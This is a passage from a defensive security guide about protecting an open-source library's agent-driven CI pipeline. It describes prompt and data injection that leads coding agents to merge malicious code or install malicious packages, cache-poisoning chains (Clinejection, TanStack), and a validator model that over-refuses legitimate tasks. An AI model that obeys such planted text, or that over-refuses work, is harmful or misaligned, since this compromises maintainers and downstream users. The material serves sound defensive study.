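A forged approval had almost the opposite effect in the experiment by Safin and colleagues. They planted one in a document that the researcher agent retrieved, and didn't tell the validator where it came from. The validator, a Gemma 4 model, approved no unsafe actions, but it treated the claim as suspicious and refused 49% to 59% of the legitimate tasks. The researchers then added a filter that removed claims of approval before the material reached the validator. False refusals fell from 49% to 7%, but the validator approved 4% of the unsafe tasks. The policy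 check stopped those.

A false approval can therefore harm the date library whether or not the review agent accepts it. If the agent accepts it, bad code may pass review. If the agent reacts as the Gemma model did, a stranger could delay a genuine fix by adding a false approval to the discussion.

### Forged records of work already done

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the agent approves a change without looking at the code, whereas the reviewers in RELAY-1 had the malicious code in front of them.

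In the text that a harness sends to the model, markers separate the user's request, the tool calls made so far and their results. In an agent data injection attack, an outsider writes text that imitates those markers, so that the model mistakes it for trusted data. The attack on a pull request works as follows:

1. The attacker submits malicious code. The pull request's description contains a fake record of a tool call that fetched the code, with a harmless change as its result.
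2. A developer asks the agent to review the pull request and merge it if it is safe.
3. The agent fetches the description. The model takes the fake record as evidence that the agent has already fetched the code too.
4. The agent reviews the harmless change and merges the malicious one.

The agent is still doing what the developer asked, so there are no suspicious instructions for a filter to detect. The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. By default, all three asked the developer for permission before merging, but they cited the fake record to justify the merge, which made the request look routine. In another attack, the researchers posted an issue comment containing what looked like a second comment by a maintainer. Agents told to apply only maintainers' fixes then ran the attacker's command. The date library's coding agent reads the original issue, so an attacker could try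 the same trick on it.

Databases have long faced similar attacks, and a common defence is escaping, which marks special characters in a user's text as ordinary ones. A conventional program follows those marks exactly, but a model only estimates where one piece of data ends and the next begins. In tests on GPT-5.2 with JSON, a common data format, fake entries succeeded 42% of the time despite escaped quotation marks, and 39% of the time even with dollar signs in place of quotation marks. Across six models, the success rate on JSON ranged from 31% to 43%. These tests used simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment, so they don't measure how often the merge attack would succeed.

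Choi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 as an agent in simulated settings such as email and banking. Ordinary instruction injection succeeded in 0.2% of attacks, while data injection succeeded in 49.1%. A filter trained to recognise injected instructions caught none of the 108 data injection attacks. The table shows how some other defences performed.

| Defence | Data injection attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
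|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes added to field names, which an attacker can't guess | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Fixed rules on tool calls (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of untrusted data (CaMeL) | 0% | 36.5% |

The date library's team has a simpler defence against the fake review. A script can fetch the code changes and put them in the review agent's prompt every time, so the agent never has to decide whether it has already fetched them. If the agent fetches them itself, the merge script can check the harness's log to see whether the agent fetched the changes for the commit it is about to merge. Both measures ensure that the model receives the real code, though it may still review it badly.

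### What several reviewers add

A team might try to make up for weak reviewers by using several. If three reviewers each miss 20% of malicious changes and their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of malicious changes (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three.

That calculation fails if one false claim can mislead all of them. Suppose a claim of prior approval persuades all three reviewers in half of the attempts and has no effect in the other half. The share of malicious changes that gets through is then:

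0.5 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.504, or about 50%.

More generally, if a claim persuades all n reviewers with probability s, and each reviewer otherwise has an independent probability m of missing the problem, the overall miss rate is s + (1 − s)mⁿ. Extra reviewers shrink only the second term. In this example, a fourth reviewer would lower the rate from 50.4% to 50.1%.

Testing each reviewer separately can hide how often all of them miss the same change. Under this attack, each reviewer misses 60% of malicious changes. Multiplying the rates for three reviewers gives an estimate that all three miss 22%, which is less than half the true figure. A team has to count these shared misses directly.

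The figure of one half is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement. RELAY-1 used checking agents from three suppliers, but Sidot reports how often each one blocked a change, not how often they all failed together. Using different suppliers may help with weaknesses specific to one model, but every reviewer still reads the same false claim.

A better way to make reviewers independent is to give them different material. One reviewer could receive only the changed code, without the description or the comments. If the false claim persuades the other two but this reviewer still misses only 20% of malicious changes, the overall miss rate falls to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008, or about 10%. An attacker could also put the claim in a code comment, so a script should strip comments from this reviewer's copy while another reviewer checks them. The merge script can also ignore claims of approval in text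 and look for approvals only where nobody but a maintainer can write.

### Tokens that can only lose scope

Even if a reviewer is fooled, the pipeline can limit how much authority passes from one agent to the next. A delegated token does this if each agent can restrict its permissions, but not widen them, before passing it on. The last agent in the chain then has at most the permissions that every earlier step allowed.

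Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a broker that applies this rule between agents and their tools:

1. A person signs in, and the broker issues a token for the task that person wants done.
2. To delegate part of the task, an agent asks the broker for a new token. The broker can only narrow the permissions. It gives the token a short life and ties it to the receiving agent.
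3. The receiving agent presents the token with each tool call. The broker checks the token, the agent's identity and the limits before it lets the call through.
4. The broker records the whole chain of delegation in a log that reveals tampering.

The two researchers compared the broker with a system in which agents share one broad token. Over 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised agent could carry out all 8,100 possible actions with the shared token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. The size of the reduction depends largely on how small the tasks were and how many actions the simulated environment contained. The test did not use a language model. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

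In the date library, a maintainer could authorise work on the leap-year issue, and the coding agent would receive a token that can push to one branch and open one pull request. A hijacked agent couldn't push to other branches, but it could still put harmful code in that pull request or describe the change as urgent.

The chain also breaks when the merge script merges the change. The change to the default branch triggers the release job, which uses its own credentials rather than a token from another agent. To keep the chain intact, the team would have to store the delegation record with the merged change and have a script in the release job check it. That script could detect that no maintainer had authorised an urgent release. The record would also help the team trace a bad release back to the issue that led to it. But it lists only who passed permissions to whom, so it wouldn't show that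 the stranger was the first to call the change urgent.

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proposes withdrawing an agent's permissions when its trust score falls. In the paper's numerical simulation, an agent lost its permissions within a few interactions of becoming unreliable. That is too slow for a release agent, because a single bad release can reach every user who updates.

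### Labels that follow untrusted content

A label can show whether an agent had read untrusted input before producing something, which the delegation record does not show. The pipeline labels the stranger's issue as untrusted and applies the same label to everything an agent produces after reading it. A fixed rule then determines what labelled material may influence.

CaMeL, the system with strict tracking in the earlier table, works this way. One model plans the task from the user's request, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. Those values carry labels, which the system checks before a tool uses the values. In strict mode, CaMeL also tracks indirect influence, such as when untrusted text determines which of two actions the agent takes. Strict mode stopped all 108 data injection attacks, but the agent could finish little more than a third of its ordinary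 tasks. Normal mode let 23.1% of the attacks through. Choi and colleagues found that normal mode lost the labels when the second model extracted a value, and they reported this to the developers as a bug.

Mandatory access control applies such rules to a whole system, and the agents can't change them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called SEAgent. It gives every agent, tool and database a fixed label and builds a graph of the information passing between them during a task. Before each tool call, it checks the path leading to that call against its rules. One rule blocks any path that starts at an unverified agent and ends at a sensitive tool, whichever agents are in between.

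The researchers used that rule against a confused deputy attack in a smart home. A search agent from an unverified supplier asked a trusted agent to unlock the front door. The trusted agent had permission to unlock it, but SEAgent blocked the call because the request had started with the search agent. The researchers found no large benchmark for such attacks, so the evidence is a single case study.

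SEAgent stopped every attack in two single-agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo, where 39% of attacks succeeded without protection. On ordinary tasks that needed two tools, accuracy fell from 79% to 71% in one setup and from 74% to 50% in another, but it rose on tasks that needed one tool or at least three. The multi-agent tests measured SEAgent's overhead with its rules switched off, so they don't show how much useful work the rules would block.

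These rules are hard to apply to the date library because outsiders' bug reports are supposed to lead to releases. If the label follows an issue into the task, the code and the package, a rule against publishing anything untrusted would block every fix an outsider requested. The team therefore has to decide what can remove the label. A maintainer's code review could remove it, but only for what the approval covers. A script that reduces the text to one of a few permitted values could also remove it. The review agent's approval shouldn't count, because the agent has read the same untrusted text and might only be repeating it.

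The label also has to persist from one job to the next. SEAgent clears its graph after each task, keeping only the history it needs for later tasks, but a release may run on a different runner days after the triage agent read the issue. Unless the repository stores the label with the commit and the release job reads it, the release agent starts without it. RELAY-1 did track such a label from the issue to the deployed code, but used it only to measure how far the attack had progressed, so the experiment doesn't show how well a rule based on the label would work.

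The labels don't need to block the whole release. The release agent could still draft the notes from marked descriptions, but a script would take the version number and any claim of urgency from fields that only maintainers can set. In the five-step attack, the malformed dates might still be accepted, but the stranger couldn't get the change published as an urgent patch.

### What current tools leave to the team

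Most toolkits for building agents include none of this by default. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three popular ones, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in limits on delegated authority. They ran an attack scenario on LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. MCP, the protocol that connects agents with tools, does have authorisation rules that provide for short-lived tokens and tie each token to one server, but they don't narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another or record the chain of delegation.

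Cloud services have a similar gap. According to Surapani and colleagues, agent platforms from Amazon, Google and Microsoft can restrict which kinds of tool or service an agent uses, but the agent's credential doesn't show which person's task justifies a particular call.

The date library gives each job its own token instead of sharing one between them, so a message from the coding agent doesn't give the release agent any new credentials. But the release job's token doesn't identify the issue that led to the release or show whether the issue's author was a maintainer. The merge script could store the issue number and the author's role with each merged change. It should get both from GitHub's records, since an agent's summary could repeat a stranger's claim to be a maintainer.

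## How code from a low-privilege job reaches a release

A job that can only read the repository may be able to leave a file in the build cache that the release job later runs. A record stored with each merged change can show who asked for the change, but it doesn't cover cached files because they don't pass through a merge. In May 2026 an attacker used this route to publish malicious versions of 42 packages from the JavaScript project TanStack. Three months earlier, somebody used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of the coding agent Cline, and had probably stolen the token by the same route.

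### How a cache connects two jobs

Suppose the date library depends on several hundred other libraries, which take a few minutes to download. Its jobs save time with a cache:

1. The job works out a key, usually from the operating system and a hash of the lock file, which lists the exact version of each library.
2. It asks GitHub for a cache entry with that key and unpacks the entry if there is one.
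3. If there is none, the job downloads the libraries and saves them under that key when it finishes.

The lock file is public, so a stranger can work out the cache key computed from it. GitHub's *cache action usage* warns that nobody signs or verifies a cache entry's contents, and that unpacking an entry can change files that the job later executes. Whoever writes the entry may therefore be able to run code in the job that restores it.

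On GitHub, a job can restore cache entries from its own branch or the default branch, but not from a sibling branch. An ordinary `pull_request` job saves its entries under the trial merge, where only reruns of the same pull request can restore them. However, a job started by an issue or by `pull_request_target` runs in the context of the default branch. Until June 2026, such a job could write to the set of entries that the release job reads.

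The permissions in the workflow file didn't prevent this because every job automatically receives a separate cache credential, whatever its permission settings, as GitHub explains in a proposal for changing the cache. The example pipeline's triage job could therefore supply files for the release job to run, despite its weak job token. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* adds that a job can write to the cache even if its workflow file never mentions caching.

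An attacker can't overwrite an existing cache entry, and deleting one takes a permission that a triage job normally lacks. But when a repository's cache exceeds its limit (10 GB by default), GitHub deletes the least recently used entries. An attacker can fill the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the real entry, then save a malicious one under the same key. GitHub used to clear the excess once every 24 hours. According to Khan, it has done so immediately since November 2025, which lets an attacker do all this in a single run.

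### Artifacts and reused runners

Artifacts can connect jobs in the same way. Suppose the release job publishes the package that the test job built for the pull request. The stranger's code ran in the test job, so it could have altered the package. Even a test report is dangerous if the release job unpacks it over its own scripts or passes a line from it to a shell.

GitHub-hosted runners start clean for each job, but a self-hosted runner may keep its disk between jobs. A malicious test can then leave behind an altered compiler, or a program that waits for the next job. If the release job later runs on that machine, the attacker can tamper with the release without using a cache or an artifact.

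| What the jobs share | What removes the link | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cache | The release job restores no cache | It downloads everything again |
| Artifact | The release job builds from merged code and accepts no files from pull request jobs | It repeats the build |
| Runner | Every job gets a fresh machine, or releases get their own | Start-up time or extra machines |

### Clinejection: from an issue title to publishing tokens

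Cline added a triage agent to its repository on 21 December 2025. The workflow used Claude Code Action with the setting that lets anyone start it, which Daelman had warned about that month, and gave the agent a shell. The job token could read code and write to issues, and the only other secret in the job was the model key. Khan described how an attacker could get from there to Cline's publishing tokens:

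1. The attacker opens an issue whose title looks like an error message and tells the agent to install a helper package before continuing. The workflow copies the title into the prompt.
2. The agent installs the package, whose install script runs the attacker's code. The model has no chance to inspect the script first.
3. The code floods the cache until GitHub deletes the real entries, then saves malicious ones under the keys that the nightly release will look for.
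4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly release restores those entries. The attacker's code now runs in a job that holds publishing tokens and can send them out.

The nightly tokens could also publish production releases. The two stores that carry Cline's editor extension tie each token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline used the same npm package for nightly and production versions. The production workflow did not restore a cache, and Cline says its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but neither precaution stops someone who has stolen a nightly token.

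Khan tested the first two steps in a copy of the repository, using his own model key. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the payload in every attempt, though he doesn't report how many he made. He didn't poison Cline's real cache, but he had used the technique in earlier disclosures, and his tool for it, Cacheract, was public.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had the same weakness as Cline. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes a similar attack chain that began with a prompt injection in the workflow that labels issues, then used a sandbox escape and cache poisoning. Its target was the Codex package on npm.

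### How Cline's token stayed active

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act until he published it on 9 February. Somebody else may have found it before then, because several nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February failed in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of Cacheract.

Within 30 minutes of Khan's publication, Cline removed the triage workflow and began replacing its credentials. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to hold working tokens for npm and one of the extension stores. Khan passed the warning to Cline, which replied that it had revoked every old token.

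Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that the exposed npm token stayed active because the team had deleted the wrong one. The team then checked npm's token page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. Cline now verifies the credential itself after each rotation, for instance by testing that the old one no longer works.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Apart from the version number, the only change was an install script that added OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* gives StepSecurity's figure of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. Some of these may have been repeated or automated,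 so fewer people may have been affected.

Rizwan's account is conclusive about which token the publisher used and why it still worked, but less so about the theft. Rizwan attributes the theft to the triage agent and the shared cache, but describes only what an attacker could do and publishes no log of anyone doing it. The failed nightly runs suggest that somebody did poison the cache. Khan couldn't tell whether that person got in through the triage agent, although he considered it the most obvious path.

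### TanStack: the same route without an agent

TanStack had a workflow that measured how each pull request changed the size of its packages and posted the result as a comment. It used `pull_request_target`, which the developers knew was risky, so they ran the fork's code in one job with read-only permissions and posted the comment from another. The first job had `persist-credentials: false`, the setting that Isbarov and colleagues recommend for every project. But it also ran a shared setup step, and SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* shows that this step used a cache with the same key as the release workflow.

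TanStack's own account, by Tanner Linsley, is available in traeai's *Postmortem*. It gives this sequence for 11 May 2026, in UTC:

- **10:49.** The attacker opens a pull request from a fork. The ordinary tests wait for a maintainer's approval, which never comes. The size check starts at once, because `pull_request_target` bypasses that approval.
- **11:11.** The attacker adds malicious code, and the size check builds and runs it.
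- **11:29.** The job saves a 1.1 GB cache entry with the attacker's files in it, available to the default branch.
- **11:31.** The attacker makes the pull request identical to the default branch, so that it shows no changed files, and closes it.
- **19:15.** A maintainer merges an unrelated fix, which starts the release workflow. The workflow restores the poisoned entry. Its tests fail, so GitHub skips the publishing step.
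- **19:20.** The attacker's code, running in the same job, takes an identity token from the runner's memory and publishes the packages itself.
- **19:26.** A second release run, started by another merge, publishes a second set.

The attacker published 84 malicious versions, two for each of the 42 packages. The malware stole credentials from machines that installed it. An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50, before TanStack had noticed it. Linsley considered it lucky that the payload broke the tests, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

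SafeDep instead claims that the attacker stole a GitHub login token during the release and used it to publish to npm. The attacker did post such a token in a commit message at 19:50, but this shows only that they had it, not that they published with it. According to Linsley, the uploads were authenticated by an identity token through npm's trusted publishing, and nobody stole an npm token. TanStack could see its own release runs, and its account explains how packages appeared even though the publishing step was skipped. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, also attributes the uploads to trusted publishing, but its entry closely follows TanStack's wording and may not be independent. The login token was therefore probably a second stolen credential that was not used for publishing.

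Trusted publishing, which Cline has since adopted, removes the need for a stored token like the one Cline failed to revoke. It didn't protect TanStack. Linsley found that any code running in the approved workflow could obtain a token and publish without further review.

### Comparing the two chains

| Link | Cline | TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider supplied | An issue title (the likely route) | Code in a pull request |
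| What ran the attacker's code | The triage agent, by installing a package | A build script |
| Job's access to the repository | Read code, write to issues | Read code |
| How the code reached the release | The shared cache | The shared cache |
| What started the release job | A nightly schedule | A merge by a maintainer |
| Credential stolen | A stored npm token | A short-lived identity token |
| When the attacker published | Days after the exposure became public | During the release run |
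| Result | One unauthorised version | 84 malicious versions |

Only the Cline chain needed an agent. In the TanStack attack, the attacker got code execution from an ordinary build script, but the rest of the attack would have worked the same way if an agent had provided that first step. Agents matter because they make the first step easier. Even if a project never runs code from forks in a privileged job, a triage agent with a shell can give the author of an issue the same opportunity to run code.

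*TanStack Compromised* (Lupin & Holmes, 2026) claims that the company's product, Depi, mapped the TanStack path on 16 April, almost four weeks before the attack. Depi compared the workflows and found one that ran code from forks and shared a cache with a release workflow. The company sells this service, so the claim needs independent confirmation. Still, public files showed that the workflow ran fork code and shared the cache, and a team that drew the cache on its influence graph could have found the path the same way.

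### Which control would have broken each chain

| Control | Cline | TanStack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny the triage agent a shell and file-writing tools | Stops it | No effect | The agent can't run code to reproduce a bug |
| Run fork code only under `pull_request` | No effect | Stops it | The job gets no secrets and can't post comments |
| Keep outsiders' jobs from writing to the release's cache | Stops it | Stops it | Those jobs can't save files for later runs |
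| Restore no cache in release jobs | Stops it | Stops it | A few minutes per release |
| Publish from a separate job | Protects the tokens | Protects the token | An extra job and a handover to maintain |
| Use a fresh runner for each job | No effect | No effect | Start-up time |

The entries for Cline are based on the assumption that the thief used the route Khan described. If the date library's team could adopt only one of these controls, it should stop restoring caches in the release job. This control works however the attacker got into the less privileged job. It makes releases slower, but they happen less often than test runs, so the lost time matters less. Cline and TanStack both adopted it after their incidents.

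Separate caches also work, but only if GitHub enforces the separation. Prefixing keys with `release-` isn't enough, because an attacker who can run code in the triage job can save an entry under any key. GitHub recommends avoiding caches in release workflows. If a team has to use one, GitHub suggests measures such as signing the entries and checking the signatures before use. Signing only helps if the triage job can't access the signing key.

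Publishing from a separate job needs more care. The build job installs the libraries, runs the tests and saves the finished package as an artifact, but has no permission to request an identity token. The publishing job has that permission but only uploads the artifact, without restoring a cache, fetching code or running scripts from the package. At TanStack, the tests failed, so a publishing job that required them to pass would never have started.

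A careful attacker could instead alter the package during the build and let the tests pass. The publishing job would then upload the altered package. Isolation keeps the attacker from taking the token and publishing at will, but it doesn't make the build trustworthy. The team should combine isolation with a release build that uses no cache.

Fresh runners wouldn't have helped in either case. They remove only what an earlier job left on disk or running in memory, and a new machine restores the same poisoned cache entry as an old one.

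TanStack also moved its size check to `pull_request`. According to Masiero in *After cyberattacks*, it considered a much more restrictive control too, accepting pull requests only by invitation. That would keep strangers' code out of the workflows, but an open-source project would also lose fixes from people it doesn't know yet.

### What GitHub and npm have changed

Since 26 June 2026, GitHub has given jobs that an outsider can start read-only access to the default branch's cache (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, GitHub, 2026). This should stop both chains at the cache. Jobs started by a push, a schedule, a manual request or a few other events can still write to it.

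In the example pipeline, the new rule removes the edge from the triage job's cache to the release job, as long as an issue or comment starts the triage job. But the rule depends on what started the job, not on who wrote the text the agent reads. If the team runs the triage agent every night on all new issues, the schedule gives its job write access to the cache, and the edge returns. The same is true if the triage job uses `workflow_dispatch`, the trigger for manual requests, to start the coding agent, which also reads the stranger's issue.

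GitHub's newer `cache-mode` setting covers these cases. *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (Gooding, 2026) reported in September that GitHub now supports it. In GitHub's earlier proposal, a workflow or job could choose `write` (the default), `read` or `none`, and the cache service would enforce the choice. GitHub suggested `none` for jobs that run agents. The date library's release job should also use `none`, since `read` would still let it restore a poisoned entry.

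Version 7 of GitHub's fetch action would have refused the fetch that TanStack's size check made. GitHub planned to extend the refusal to all older supported major versions on 16 July, but says workflows pinned to an exact version won't receive it automatically. TanStack's size check was pinned to version 6.0.2, so it would have stayed vulnerable until somebody changed the version.

npm has made changes that take effect after an attacker has already reached the release job. GitHub, which owns npm, introduced staged publishing in May 2026. Projects that opt in can upload a version automatically, but npm holds it until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor. This could have stopped the unauthorised releases of both Cline and TanStack. For a project with nightly releases, it means an approval every night, and the maintainer still has to notice if something is wrong with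 the package.

By default, version 12 of npm also disables install scripts and dependencies fetched directly from a Git repository. The unauthorised Cline package relied on an install script, and the TanStack malware arrived through a Git dependency. These defaults protect developers who install a bad package, provided they use version 12 and haven't turned the features back on.

Trusted publishing was also vulnerable because npm identified the approved repository by name alone. If a project renamed or deleted its repository, a stranger could claim the old name and publish the package. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that a configuration now expires after 48 hours unless npm has validated it, and that the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. It isn't clear whether npm also tied existing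 configurations to permanent identities for projects that had already published, so a team that has renamed or moved its repository should check its settings.

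## Compromised packages, workflow steps and agent tools

A release job that restores no cache and builds only merged code can still publish malware if it installs a malicious library. The date library's pipeline also uses workflow steps, tools and a model that other people maintain. Each supplier has an edge to every job that uses its work, so it can reach that job without opening an issue or a pull request.

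Attackers are using these edges more often. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) cites an Open Source Security Foundation count in which reported malicious packages rose 1,444% from 2024 to 2025. Better detection would also raise that count, so the increase probably overstates the growth in attacks.

### When other people's code and text take effect

| What the project takes | When it takes effect | With which privileges |
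|---|---|---|
| Package | During installation, if install scripts are on; otherwise when a test, a build or the website loads it | Those of the job or server that loads it |
| Workflow step (action) | When the job reaches that step | Everything the job can reach, including its tokens |
| Security scanner | When it scans a change or a release | Those of its job, which has to let it read all the code |
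| Container image | When the job or the website starts | Those of the job or server |
| Editor extension for an agent | When the editor loads it, often after an automatic update | Those of the developer's own account |
| Tool server | Its code when it starts; its text when the agent reads a tool's description or result | Its own credentials; through its text, the agent's |
| Instruction file | When the harness starts | The agent's |
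| Model | At every call | None of its own, but it chooses how the agent uses its tools |

An action that only applies labels in the triage job can therefore also get at the model key.

The row for editor extensions adds the maintainers' own computers, which the influence graph left out. A maintainer's extensions run under the account she uses to merge changes and approve deployments, so her computer belongs on the graph with all those permissions.

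### Moved version tags

A workflow usually names an action by its repository and a version, such as `actions-cool/issues-helper@v3`. The `v3` is a tag, a label that points to one commit (a saved state of the repository). Anyone who can write to the action's repository can point the tag at a different commit. GitHub looks up the tag each time the workflow runs, so the job can run new code even if nobody has changed the project's own files.

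On 18 May 2026 an attacker moved every tag of issues-helper, the action whose malware read credentials from the runner's memory. Sharma (2026), in *actions-cool/issues-helper GitHub Action Compromised*, counted 53 tags, each pointing to its own malicious commit. The commit messages imitated the maintainer's style, but the attacker created all 53 commits in 3 minutes and 16 seconds. Twenty minutes later the same thing happened to the 15 tags of a second action from the same organisation. None of the new commits belonged to the action's normal history, so a maintainer reading that history would not have seen them. The Hacker News reports that GitHub later disabled access to the repository.

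Only workflows that referenced the action by the full hash of a known good commit were unaffected. Git computes this hash from the commit's files and history, so changed code has a different hash. An attacker can move a tag to the changed code, but a workflow pinned to the hash still fetches the original commit. Container image tags such as `latest` can also be moved, and referencing an image by its digest, which identifies its exact contents, gives similar protection.

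Pinning an action to a hash protects the date library only if the hash identifies a trustworthy commit. If the coding agent opens a pull request that updates an action to a new hash, the review agent can't tell from the hash alone whether the commit came from the maintainer or an attacker. A script can check that the commit is in the history of one of the action's branches. Checking that a tag points to the commit isn't enough, since every tag of issues-helper pointed to a malicious commit.

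The hash also covers only the action's own files. If the action downloads the latest version of a program each time it runs, the program can still change.

### Security scanners and AI tools as targets

From February to May 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised open-source packages on npm, PyPI and Docker Hub. Its targets included Trivy, a security scanner, and LiteLLM, a gateway that programs use to call language models. Tools like these already have much of the access an attacker wants. A scanner has to read the code it checks and often runs in a job that also has secrets. A gateway normally needs keys for the models behind it.

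The consultancy Thoughtworks, citing research by Wiz, says the attackers in each case used stolen credentials within hours and then explored the victims' cloud accounts. Vanderlee and Carrera saw the group try to move from compromised AI software into the rest of a victim's network. The group sold stolen data or passed it to partners who demanded ransoms.

The date library's team can limit the damage by running its scanner in a separate job with a read-only token, no secrets and network access only to the sites it needs. A compromised scanner would then have little to steal, though it could still report a bad change as clean.

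On 29 October 2026, an attacker replaced the listing for Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor, with a malicious version. It was available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). The malicious code ran on developers' computers as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added the attacker's key to the keys allowed to log in to the computer, then opened a tunnel to the attacker's server. It also sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials.

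On most Macs and Windows machines, the attacker still couldn't log in because turning on the remote login service required administrator rights that the extension lacked. Removing the extension didn't remove the startup scripts it had installed, so Cursor advised users to isolate affected machines and consider rebuilding them. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Microsoft found no malicious copy in its own marketplace or on npm. Accounts differ on whether the Open VSX marketplace also carried one.

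Checking the publisher's name would not have helped here, because the listing was the real one, but it does work against imitations such as the 77 extensions that Open VSX removed in August 2026. These copied the names and descriptions of real extensions but came from unrelated accounts. Nineteen of them reported which repository the developer had open and which CI system the editor was running in, according to The Hacker News' *Open VSX Removes 77 Malicious Evil Twin Extensions Exfiltrating Developer Data* (2026).

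A malicious editor extension on one employee's device can expose a company's internal code. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported in its alert *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories* that attackers had published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for the editor VS Code. The editor's automatic updates could install it without any action by the developer. One copy reached a GitHub employee's device, and the attackers took about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories (the figure is from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert*).

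The same CISA alert covers Megalodon, a campaign that put credential-stealing workflows directly into public repositories. Cybersecurity Dive reports more than 5,500 affected repositories, chosen because their branch protection was weak. CISA advises teams to look for changes by accounts with names like `build-bot` and `ci-bot`. Such changes are easy to overlook in a project where agents commit code every day.

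### How Mini Shai-Hulud publishes itself

TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It was behind the malicious TanStack packages, and it went on to infect packages from projects that had nothing to do with TanStack's cache. The Hacker News describes how it spreads:

1. A developer's computer or a CI job installs or loads an infected package, and the malware runs.
2. The malware collects credentials for GitHub, cloud services and AI tools, and sends them to the attackers.
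3. It looks for an npm token that can publish without a second authentication factor.
4. It lists every other package that the same maintainer publishes.
5. It publishes infected versions of those packages. In a CI job, it can also exchange an identity token for permission to publish, as happened at TanStack.
6. Other projects install the new versions, and the cycle starts again.

OX Security counted more than 170 infected packages on npm and PyPI, including client libraries for Mistral's models and a tool server for agents. An earlier worm, Shai-Hulud, had infected over 500 packages by September 2025, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025).

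The SANS Internet Storm Center reports that GitHub responded by cancelling about 61,274 npm tokens that could publish without a second factor. This removes the tokens sought in step 3 but does not prevent the exchange of identity tokens in step 5. The worm's source code appeared on GitHub in May 2026, and modified copies were running within hours.

The damage an infected library can do to the date library depends on which job loads it. The test job has no secrets and can't publish anything, so the worm can't spread from it. If the infected library runs in a release job that can request the registry's identity token, the date library becomes the next infected package. If a separate job does the publishing, the malware can only alter the package during the build.

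The malware also installs hooks in Claude Code and VS Code that run it again whenever either program starts. These hooks disappear when a fresh runner is discarded but remain on a maintainer's computer. The Hacker News also reports that the malware creates a token, checks every 60 seconds whether it still works, and deletes the files in the owner's home directory if the owner has revoked the token. A team should therefore disconnect an infected computer and copy its disk before revoking any tokens.

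### Packages written to attract coding agents

A coding agent that needs a function often searches for a package and judges it by its documentation. In the PromptMink campaign, attackers appear to have written documentation for such agents to read. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, attributes the campaign to a North Korean group and counts 60 packages with more than 300 published versions over seven months.

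The packages had two layers, with bait packages depending on malicious ones. The bait packages offered working functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malware. Each listed many popular libraries as dependencies, along with one or two malicious packages that stole secrets. When npm removed a malicious package on 7 October 2025, the attackers uploaded the same code under a new name that day and updated the bait packages, which kept their reputation throughout, to use it.

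On 28 February 2026 a cryptocurrency trading project added one of the bait packages in a commit co-authored by Claude Opus. A month earlier, a bot on a forum for AI agents had described using the same package because it had a function the bot needed.

These cases show that agents took part in adding the bait packages. They don't establish Pezo's larger claim that the packages fooled agents more often than people, because he doesn't count the human developers who installed them. The co-author line also doesn't show whether the model or the developer chose the package. Pezo's employer, ReversingLabs, sells package scanning. Still, he identifies a real advantage for attackers, who can test their documentation on the same models that developers use and rewrite it until the models recommend the package.

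An agent may also ask for a package that doesn't exist, because its model has made up a plausible name. The installation fails unless an attacker has registered that name. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., USENIX Security 2025) tested 16 models and found that, on average, at least 5.2% of the packages suggested by commercial models and 21.7% of those suggested by open ones didn't exist. In ten repeats of prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back every time, so an attacker could predict which names to register.

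Those models are several generations old and wrote code without looking anything up, so the rates don't apply to current agents. An agent that checks the registry will reject an unregistered package name, but it will accept one that an attacker has recently registered.

The date library's team can handle both problems with a script that compares the lock file in a pull request with the one on the default branch and blocks the merge until a maintainer approves any new package names. Because the lock file includes the dependencies of dependencies, this also catches a familiar package that adds a malicious one in an update, as one of the PromptMink baits did in version 1.0.2.

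### A dependency that writes the agent's instructions

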